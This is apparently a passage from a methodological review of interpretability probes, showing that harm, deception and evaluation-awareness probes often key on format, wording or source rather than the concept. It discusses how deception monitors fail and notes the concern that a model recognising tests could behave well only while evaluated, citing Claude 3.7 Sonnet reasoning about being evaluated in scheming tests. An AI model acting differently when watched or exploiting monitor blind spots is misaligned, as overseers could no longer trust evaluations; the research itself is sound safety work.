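A direct test for surface cues requires prompts that have the cue without the property, or the property without the cue. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each prompt with benign ones while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original prompts and tested them on the cleaned ones.

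The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a probe classifies one correctly when it labels it benign. The probes' accuracy was 8% to 37% on these prompts, compared with at least 98.6% on the original data. They therefore raised false alarms on 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts.

This is stronger evidence than the naive Bayes result because a probe that responded only to harm, or only to words like "bomb", would have labelled the cleaned prompts benign. GPT-4o had removed both, but the remaining phrasing was usually enough to trigger the probe.

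GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless content. The table gives the share of prompts labelled correctly for two of the six combinations.

| Model and harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical structure and phrasing of the harmful datasets, but two other explanations fit the same results.

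The cleaned prompts may simply be oddly worded. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Another cleaned phrase, "make a bread", is ungrammatical. If the probes had learned to flag odd writing, they would flag many cleaned prompts but not fluent paraphrases. One could test this by making similar sound-alike substitutions in ordinary Alpaca prompts and checking whether false alarms also rise.

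The recovery after paraphrasing may also come from a tendency to label anything unfamiliar benign. Wang and colleagues found this tendency in their tests on unseen datasets, even for harmful prompts. A paraphrase no longer resembles the harmful training data, so the probe would label it benign whatever its content. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would test this explanation. If the probe labelled those benign too, its success on the harmless paraphrases would be weak evidence that it can recognise harmless content.

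These probes fail as detectors of harm under either explanation, because the way a prompt is written largely determines the label. The distinction still matters, because a researcher who blames phrasing would vary the sentence structures in the training data, which might not help if the real problem is how unusual the prompts are.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. The models had no training examples from these datasets, so they couldn't have learned quirks of their phrasing. But the prompts were the uncleaned ones, which contain many dangerous words. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

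### Violent words in harmless sentences

Cleaning removes dangerous words and keeps the form. XSTest allows the reverse test. Its 250 safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and its 200 unsafe prompts use the same words in harmful requests, as in "How can I kill a person?" Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, which suggests that the probes relied on individual words as well as phrasing.

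Tsatsos trained harm probes on XSTest itself and got a better result. Because the alarming words occur in both classes, a probe gains little by learning them. Each test held out a group of prompt types, with the safe and unsafe versions kept together. The probes beat the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. Activations therefore contain information about harm that this kind of text classifier can't easily extract. Probes are more likely to use that information when keywords don't help separate the classes in the training data.

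The probe's advantage was less reliable on 2,474 prompts from two other collections, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model. At the lower end, the text alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's performance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for a different property. They trained a TF-IDF classifier and a probe on synthetic conversations, and the classifier did significantly worse than the probe on their evaluation datasets.

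### Inserting a feature's top tokens

Researchers can also use cue words to test the features of a sparse autoencoder. They often look for "reasoning features" by comparing feature activity on written reasoning with activity on ordinary text. Written reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "let's", so a feature for the word "wait" would easily pass as a reasoning feature.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active. They then inserted a few of these tokens into web text, either alone or with the words that usually precede them, and measured the change in the feature's peak activation as

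d = (mean with insertions − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

They counted a feature as token-driven to some degree if the change was statistically significant and d was at least 0.2 with at least one way of inserting tokens. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination met this standard. If activations are normally distributed, though, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56, barely above chance. Between 23% and 66% of features met the stricter standard of 0.8, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

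The inserted tokens also make the text odd, and the comparison was with untouched text, so some of the change might be a response to the disruption. Inserting the top tokens of an unrelated feature would show how much of the change comes from disruption alone.

A feature can respond strongly to a token and still track reasoning. Suppose a feature's activation is 0 on ordinary text, 5 on "wait" in a sentence about a bus, and 9 on "wait" when the model is about to correct a mistake. Inserting "wait" into web text would raise the activation from 0 to 5, so the feature would count as token-driven. But it also distinguishes between two uses of the word, one of which involves reasoning. Comparing the feature's activation on the same token inside and outside reasoning would reveal this. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning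 around it.

Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting, then wrote ordinary text meant to activate it and paraphrased reasoning passages to keep their meaning without activating it. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half the feature's maximum activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

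That standard is demanding, because a feature that was right on 99% of normal text could still fail it. A search for counterexamples shows that they exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The result does rule out the claim that any of these features is active exactly when the text contains reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model an activation as

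h = a v + b g

where v is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature activity. In an idealised autoencoder whose features match these directions exactly, the best solution moves every feature's strength towards zero by λ/2 and drops any that are smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. For the varying part, the expected squared length that survives is at most

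b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

where φ is the standard normal density. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions for the varying part. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. Each varying component has a typical size of only 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and at most about 5% of the squared length survives in total. Real autoencoders don't start with perfectly matched features, so this is a reason for suspicion rather than a prediction. It also implies that missing reasoning features are weak evidence about the language model, which may hold the information in a form that the autoencoder discards.

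### Honest text that resembles deception

Deception probes have a similar weakness, because training examples of deception usually contain false statements, role-play or instructions to lie. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) wrote honest test cases with the same cues. In one, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student and recites a line supplied in the prompt, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week," without deceiving anyone. In other cases, the model has to be obviously sarcastic, play a game of giving only wrong answers, state the sincere beliefs of a medieval peasant, or translate somebody else's lie.

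They tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B. The Instructed-Pairs probe was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The Roleplaying probe was trained on scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

| Honest test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87% to 100% for both probes |
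| Medieval peasant | 4% Instructed-Pairs, 96% Roleplaying |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

The Instructed-Pairs probe had the lower rate on every test. The peasant result suggests that the probe depends less on false content or role-play, but it still failed on recital and sarcasm.

Some of the low rates may have causes other than the probe failing to detect lies. In the published example of the alien test, the model correctly names Russia as the world's largest country, so its reply contains no falsehood to trigger a probe. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model surrounds the lie with helpful commentary such as "This translation maintains the same tone and meaning". Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole reply, so the commentary could have diluted a high score on the lie itself.

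Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes to tell whether a factual statement followed an honest or a deceptive instruction. They varied the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. They infer that the probes capture an intent to deceive. But each pair of training examples differs only in its instruction, so a probe could instead be detecting some other trace of what the instruction said.

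Matching the instruction to the type of deception seemed to help. The average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689 for a standard instruction pair, 0.721 for the best single alternative, and 0.797 when the researchers chose the best pair for each dataset from a set written for specific types of deception. The last figure is optimistic because they chose the pairs after seeing the test results. In tests on synthetic data where they knew the type of deception in advance, matched probes still often beat the standard one.

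### Does a role-played falsehood count as a lie?

Labelling role-play as honest is open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a role-playing model to an actor, who says false things knowing that the audience understands they are fiction. On this view, a probe for deceptive intent should not flag role-play. Someone who wants to catch false information before it reaches a user might still want it flagged.

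von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, take the second view. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when the model is playing someone who believes it. By this definition, many of the alarms that Gupta and colleagues count as errors would be correct. The same probe output can thus be a failure in one study and a success in the other, so a false-positive rate means little without the definition behind it.

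von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half in the default role and half in roles such as flat-earther or Ptolemaic astronomer. Most existing probes appeared to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed the default one, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the same role-play prompt.

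They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a game reward false answers, so the model assigns the next false answer a higher probability than the true one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, but it is not instructed to express that belief. In the compliance test, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and they compare the wrong but correctly formatted "[11]" with the right but incorrectly formatted "(13)".

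The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Scenarios with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
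| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The likelihood test checks whether a probe is responding to unusual text. In the original role-play data, the true answer was more probable in 83% of pairs, so a probe could have done fairly well by flagging improbable text. Two of the earlier probes in the table still separated true from false answers perfectly when that relationship was reversed, which is evidence against this explanation for those two.

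Compliance was a bigger problem. An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the wrong, obedient answer above the right, disobedient one. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test. The exception scored 0.956, but in the belief test it ranked every false answer above every true one. The probes could still respond to truth as well as compliance, because when the two always conflict, the score shows only which has the stronger influence.

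The probe in the last row, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, performed best. Its training data included questions with an order to give the wrong answer, so obeying meant answering falsely. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play characters.

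A probe can pass all three tests and still fail on role-play. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored close to 1 on each test, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. Some cue that none of the three tests isolates must have reversed the probe's ranking.

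## Varying format and content separately: the case of test awareness

Cleaning prompts or inserting cue words changes one thing at a time in an existing dataset. A factorial design instead combines each kind of content with each format so that neither predicts the other, as in the earlier table of harmful and harmless commands and questions.

Researchers have used this design on probes for test awareness (also called evaluation awareness), a model's ability to recognise that a prompt comes from a test and not from ordinary use. Test awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. It is hard to probe for because test prompts tend to look like exams, while users' prompts look like messages.

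### Probes for test awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for test awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. They built their main probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed by the answer "Yes" or "No". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations at the two kinds of answer. They scored it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from deployment (real use). Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations.

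Nguyen and colleagues didn't include word counts in their baselines, though word counts recover SAD's labels almost perfectly. SAD's test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its deployment prompts are requests from real users. The probe also flagged 37% to 100% of the prompts in four collections of deception tests, and Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that such tests look artificial to models. But they noticed that real users' maths questions could also trigger the probe if they resembled benchmark problems, as would happen with a probe for exam format.

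Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that test awareness grows with model size according to a power law. Their score for each model was

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

so a direction that ranks the two classes in reverse order counts as much as one that ranks them correctly. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, and cited reports that this family had seen benchmark data in training.

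Manek (2026) included Qwen in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no such law. Scores in the Qwen 2.5 family rose and fell as size increased. In Gemma 2, AUROC dropped from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

### Crossing purpose with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova asked whether such probes detect the purpose of a prompt or its layout. The dataset has four cells:

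| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as exam questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue | Messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. Its instructions were to keep the user's task and not to mention a test.

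A probe could have used length to tell exam questions from ShareGPT messages, since the median exam question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova sorted the exam questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two cells. Devbunova did not match the other two cells for length, so the MuTual lines remained shorter and the rewritten messages slightly longer.

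The table shows how often two probes classified prompts as tests, using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained only on exam questions and free-form ShareGPT messages, the contrast used in earlier studies. The second probe was trained on all four cells.

| Training data | Exam questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
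| Two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's answer matched the format of the message in every combination of format and content. Rewriting an everyday request with the layout of an exam changed the probe's answer. Rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. Some rewrites in the first version accidentally included an answer, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of that version, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect.

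Training the probe on all four cells reduced its error on rewritten messages to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label.

### Purpose or source

The second probe may have got its scores by recognising the topics that ShareGPT users ask about and the style of MuTual's dialogues, because both real-use cells come from ShareGPT and all the free-form test prompts come from MuTual. Devbunova tested the probe on a held-out fifth of the same data, which wouldn't reveal this.

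The probe's perfect score on MuTual is suspicious. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, so each prompt is a single line of conversation with little to show that it belongs to a test. The probe more likely detected the style or length of the lines.

Results on new sources point the same way. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Yet the second probe flagged all or nearly all of the lines of small talk from MuTual. Both kinds of text could plausibly come from a real user, so the model having no reason to suspect a test doesn't explain why the probe flagged only the small talk.

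A stricter check would hold out whole datasets, as in the earlier tests of harm probes. When *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this with 29 datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy across them was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, avoided the problem by building probes from separate contrastive prompts and testing them on Devbunova's dataset. In ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. That suggests some signal beyond format, but each figure is the best of 25 to 47 layers, and the averages over layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60.

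### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël kept the task's text and format the same and changed only the notice around it. Six notices announced a test, and six described real use. Pairing each test notice with each real-use notice gave 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average activation under the real-use notice from the average under the test notice, then scored the resulting direction on SAD with the formula Chaudhary and colleagues used.

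These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. The test notice is the same each time and describes a trial monitored by human supervisors.

| Real-use notice | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
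| Private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that test awareness grows with model size if they chose the agent notice, but that it shrinks if they chose the private chat. Of the correlations for all 36 pairs, 21 were positive and 15 were negative. The correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the range of these correlations.

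A correlation over four models is fragile, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the high score of the smallest model. Still, the trends don't depend much on which SAD prompts Noël used. When Noël computed the 36 slopes separately on two halves of the prompts, the two sets correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples. Both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

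The framings change the direction as well as its score. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built on different halves of the tasks, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. The average for directions from different pairs was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a cosine near zero, so the framings share something. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all the framings, 40% to the test notice and 32% to the real-use notice. The common component might be test awareness or vocabulary that test notices tend to share.

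### Dividing the variance

A score depends on the model, the framing and the prompts used for scoring, which Noël calls items. Comparing averages shows how much each contributes to the variance in scores. If some models score higher than others on average across all framings and items, that variance is due to the model. If one framing raises every model's score, that variance is due to the framing. The remaining variance includes interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

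Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The models have the same average score, and so do the framings. All the variance comes from the interaction between model and framing, because the framing determines which model scores higher. If Model A had scored 0.70 under both framings and Model B 0.60 under both, all the variance would have come from the model, as it should in a good measure of models.

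In the four Qwen2.5 models, only 0.8% of the variance belonged to the model. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item. This determines how one could improve the measurement. With k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

R = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘf and σ²ₘᵢ are the model's interactions with framing and item, and σ²ᵣ is the remainder. A value of 1 would mean that the scores rank models perfectly consistently. With one framing, R was 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the framing term stays the same. Adding framings without limit would raise it to 0.541, which is still below the conventional standard of 0.80.

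The 0.8% depends on the framings and models tested. Noël wrote the framings to differ from one another, and four models of one family may be much alike. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, but in all three families the interaction between model and framing was larger than the model's share.

Choices in the code also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers they included and how they treated whitespace tokens. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, changing the line endings in a prompt file reversed the sign of a main result.

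### A direction without content

If framings can move the score this much, one needs to know what score a meaningless direction would get. Noël adapted the idea of control tasks to answer this, using prompt pairs that Manek had released. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations for the two answers to question i. The real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The content-free direction is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

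where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs cancel whatever consistently distinguishes one kind of answer from the other. The prompts, the averaging and the choice of the best layer all stay the same.

These directions recovered between 70% and 116% of the published score for each of four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7B model, Manek's score was 0.190, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.690. Noël's content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format from Manek's code and 0.203 with the other. One model beat its baseline by two standard deviations under one format and two other models did under the other, but no model did under both.

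A meaningless direction can score this well because SAD's two classes differ in so many ways. Their activations lie apart along many axes, and an arbitrary direction picks up part of the gap. Noël estimates the typical AUROC of a random direction at one layer as

AUROC ≈ Φ(d′/√2), with d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

where δ is the difference between the class averages, tr(Σ) is the total variance within the classes, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula predicts 0.570, and the observed average was 0.599. Taking the best layer raises the score further.

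This may also explain why the random directions in Nguyen and colleagues' study reached only 0.517. The study used one layer, and a random direction ranks the classes in the wrong order about as often as in the right one. AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.35 average 0.5, but each scores 0.15 if the measure is distance from chance. If 0.517 is such an average, it doesn't show how far individual random directions lie from 0.5.

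Nayan and colleagues report an apparently much stronger result. They trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD's original prompts and tested it on rewritten ones. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or more, while the model's own accuracy when asked fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They conclude that the internal representation survives changes of format. But the rewrites only add instructions before or after the original prompt, leaving the multiple-choice questions and user requests intact, so a probe that detected only format would also keep working.

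Chaudhary and colleagues' published scaling trend has survived the one correction tried. When Noël corrected for the choice of the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël didn't test the scores against content-free directions, which would have required running all 15 models. The results from 36 framings are also a reason to expect a different trend with different prompts.

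The decision to exclude Qwen also looks doubtful. Small Qwen models outscored large ones under exactly half of Noël's framings. Contamination should affect a model under every framing, so high scores in small models under one framing aren't enough to show contamination.

Manek had also reported that the best layer for detecting tests moves earlier in larger models. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% at most. The scores of neighbouring layers are too similar to say which is best.

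### Several abilities under one name

Test awareness can also be studied without probes. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. All of them could tell the two apart fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89.

Recognition of the source may again explain some of this. In a separate crossed design, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts written by each of the six. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the judgements, although every transcript had the same correct label. All the judges found the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages with another model didn't remove the effect.

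Format also affects how models answer when asked whether a prompt is a test. When Nayan and colleagues asked open models this question on Devbunova's dataset, the best AUROC was 0.622. One Gemma model scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts and 0.508 on the crossed data, where format and content vary separately. It labelled most exam-format prompts as tests, whether or not they had started as user requests.

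Different measures of test awareness often disagree. In Manek's study, a Llama model with one billion parameters had the highest probe score, an AUROC of 0.873. When asked directly, the model was right 50.8% of the time, and only 60% of its answers were usable. A small model might hold information that it can't report, or the probe might have detected format.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probes with what models say unprompted. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the direction at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark prompts and real conversations also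 differ in topic, style and length.

Another model then judged whether each response showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of responses showed none. The correlation between these judgements and the probe's scores was below 0.19 in every model, about the same as for random directions. With so few positive cases, even a perfect probe would have a correlation well below 1, so the comparison with random directions is more informative than the size of the correlation. Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations did make the model talk more about being evaluated, so a direction can influence what a model says without predicting when the model will say it on its own.

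Nayan and colleagues correlated six measures of test awareness across 37 models. Only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation: models that were better at recognising tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). The researchers conclude that test awareness is at least three weakly related things.

Unreliable measurement could produce the same pattern. If two measures reflect one ability, their observed correlation is about

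r ≈ √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. Suppose one measure is perfect and the other is a probe with the reliability Noël found for a single framing. The correlation would be about 0.13 at the Qwen2.5 value of 0.018, and about 0.51 at the OLMo-2 value of 0.263. Probes may be more reliable across 37 varied models than within one family, but a missing correlation with a probe score is weak evidence for separate abilities. The gap between the Gemma model's two scores when asked is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a probe.

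### A failed instrument and an open question

Both Devbunova and Noël say their results don't show that models lack test awareness. As with the commands and questions, a probe can learn format from such data even if the model also represents the prompt's purpose.

Format is also evidence of a request's purpose. Ordinary users rarely send four answer options and ask for a letter, so a model that is good at recognising tests would use the layout. Test awareness differs from harm, which doesn't depend on whether a request is a command or a question. When the standard probe flags an everyday request in exam format, it may be responding to the layout alone or to the model's inference from the layout that the request is a test. The crossed dataset counts the flag as an error in both cases.

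Some evidence for test awareness doesn't come from probes. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which, in up to a third of test runs for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated. At least some models, then, sometimes explicitly consider the possibility that they are being tested. It is less clear how often models consider this without saying so, and whether any of the linear directions found so far corresponds to test awareness.

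Changes in behaviour don't settle this either. Nayan and colleagues added notices to harmful requests. Average compliance across 35 models fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the notice said a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. If the models were reacting to whether they were in a test, these opposite messages should have had opposite effects. Both notices may just have made the models more cautious.

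They also added a test-awareness direction to Llama-3.1-8B at three layers. This raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no comparable effect. So the direction can affect the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model's activations move along it during a real test. To find out, researchers would need prompts that share a format but differ in other evidence of testing, such as an implausible scenario. They would also need to draw each kind of prompt from many sources and hold some sources out of training.

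## Shuffled, nonsense and random text

Crossed datasets take work to build because someone has to write or find prompts for every combination of content and format. It is easier to alter existing prompts in a controlled way, for example by shuffling their words. This removes some properties of the text and keeps others, but it also makes the text unusual.

### One sentence, damaged in five ways

The table starts from the sentence "The angry driver threatened the young cashier with a hammer".

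| Damage | Result | What survives | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | "Hammer the with young a threatened driver cashier angry the" | Word counts, length | Syntax, most neighbouring pairs |
| Shuffle blocks of up to three words | "Cashier with a threatened the young hammer the angry driver" | Word counts, length, pairs within a block (here six of nine) | Syntax across blocks |
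| Replace content words with invented ones | "The plorky dremmer snaddled the glibbish torvin with a trosk" | Syntax, function words, word endings, number of words | Vocabulary, meaning |
| Replace content words with unrelated real ones | "The polite glacier photocopied the nervous comma with a turnip" | Syntax, real words, number of words | Topic, plausible links between words |
| Replace everything with random words | "Seven under Norway cheaply of lantern did plus quite the" | Number of words | Everything else |

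A probe that responds only to length would score all five versions about the same, although invented words usually take up more tokens than common ones.

Shuffling does less damage to short sentences than to long ones. In a random ordering of n words, two neighbours stay together in their original order with probability 1/n. A five-word sentence therefore keeps 20% of its neighbouring pairs on average, and a 50-word sentence keeps 2%.

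A shuffled sentence can also keep much of its meaning. A reader can guess from the shuffled words in the table that somebody threatened somebody with a hammer, but can't tell whether the driver or the cashier made the threat. If a probe still detects harm after a shuffle, it may be relying on keywords, or the model may have inferred the likely meaning from the words.

### Benchmarks that hardly need word order

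Around 2020, several groups used shuffling to test how much language models depend on word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT and two related models on six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They kept only examples that a classifier got right, with equal numbers from each class, so accuracy before shuffling was 100% and guessing would give 50%. Then they altered one sentence in each example. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy afterwards.

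| Task | All words shuffled | Three-word blocks shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
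| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

The classifiers scored low on CoLA because their answers were compared with the original labels. They correctly labelled most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, but only half of the original sentences had that label, so they scored about 50%. Damaging a text can change its correct label, and a researcher who keeps the old label will count right answers as errors.

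Word order mattered much less than one might expect on the other five tasks. Pham and colleagues argue that a model that understood language would reject a shuffled sentence or guess, but a person could probably tell what "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung" is asking. The noun swaps are stronger evidence that the classifiers missed the meaning, because the swaps often change a sentence's meaning while leaving its syntax intact, and the classifiers still mostly gave the same answer.

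These models had learned from ordinary text before they were given shuffled sentences. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, instead trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on shuffled text from the start. After further training on ordinary examples of each task, its average accuracy was only 3.3 points below that of a model first trained on ordinary text. As a lower baseline, they trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes any tendency for particular words to occur in the same sentence. That model was 18 points worse on average.

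Three of their tests show why the choice of test matters:

| Text used for initial training | Paraphrase task with word swaps (PAWS) | Parsing probe | Choosing the right verb form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled sentences | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 58.6% | 80.1% | 65.4% |

The parsing probe learns to link each word to the word it depends on, and its score is the percentage it links correctly. It did almost as well on a model trained only on random words as on a normal one. The test of choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" uses no probe and instead compares the probabilities the model gives to the two forms. Both damaged models did poorly on this test, where chance is 50%. The probe had evidently learned much of the parsing from its own training labels, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give reason to suspect.

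An earlier paper, Kodner and Gupta (2020), *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, made a similar point about tests that don't use probes. It reproduced a published result about syntax using a model that counts short word sequences and a neural network trained on scrambled input.

### Word order that survived the shuffle

Models like RoBERTa add a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that encodes the token's position. Sinha and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text without these embeddings scored only 57.2% on PAWS, while the model trained on shuffled text with them scored 89.7%. If shuffling had destroyed all information about order, it is hard to see why position embeddings would be so useful.

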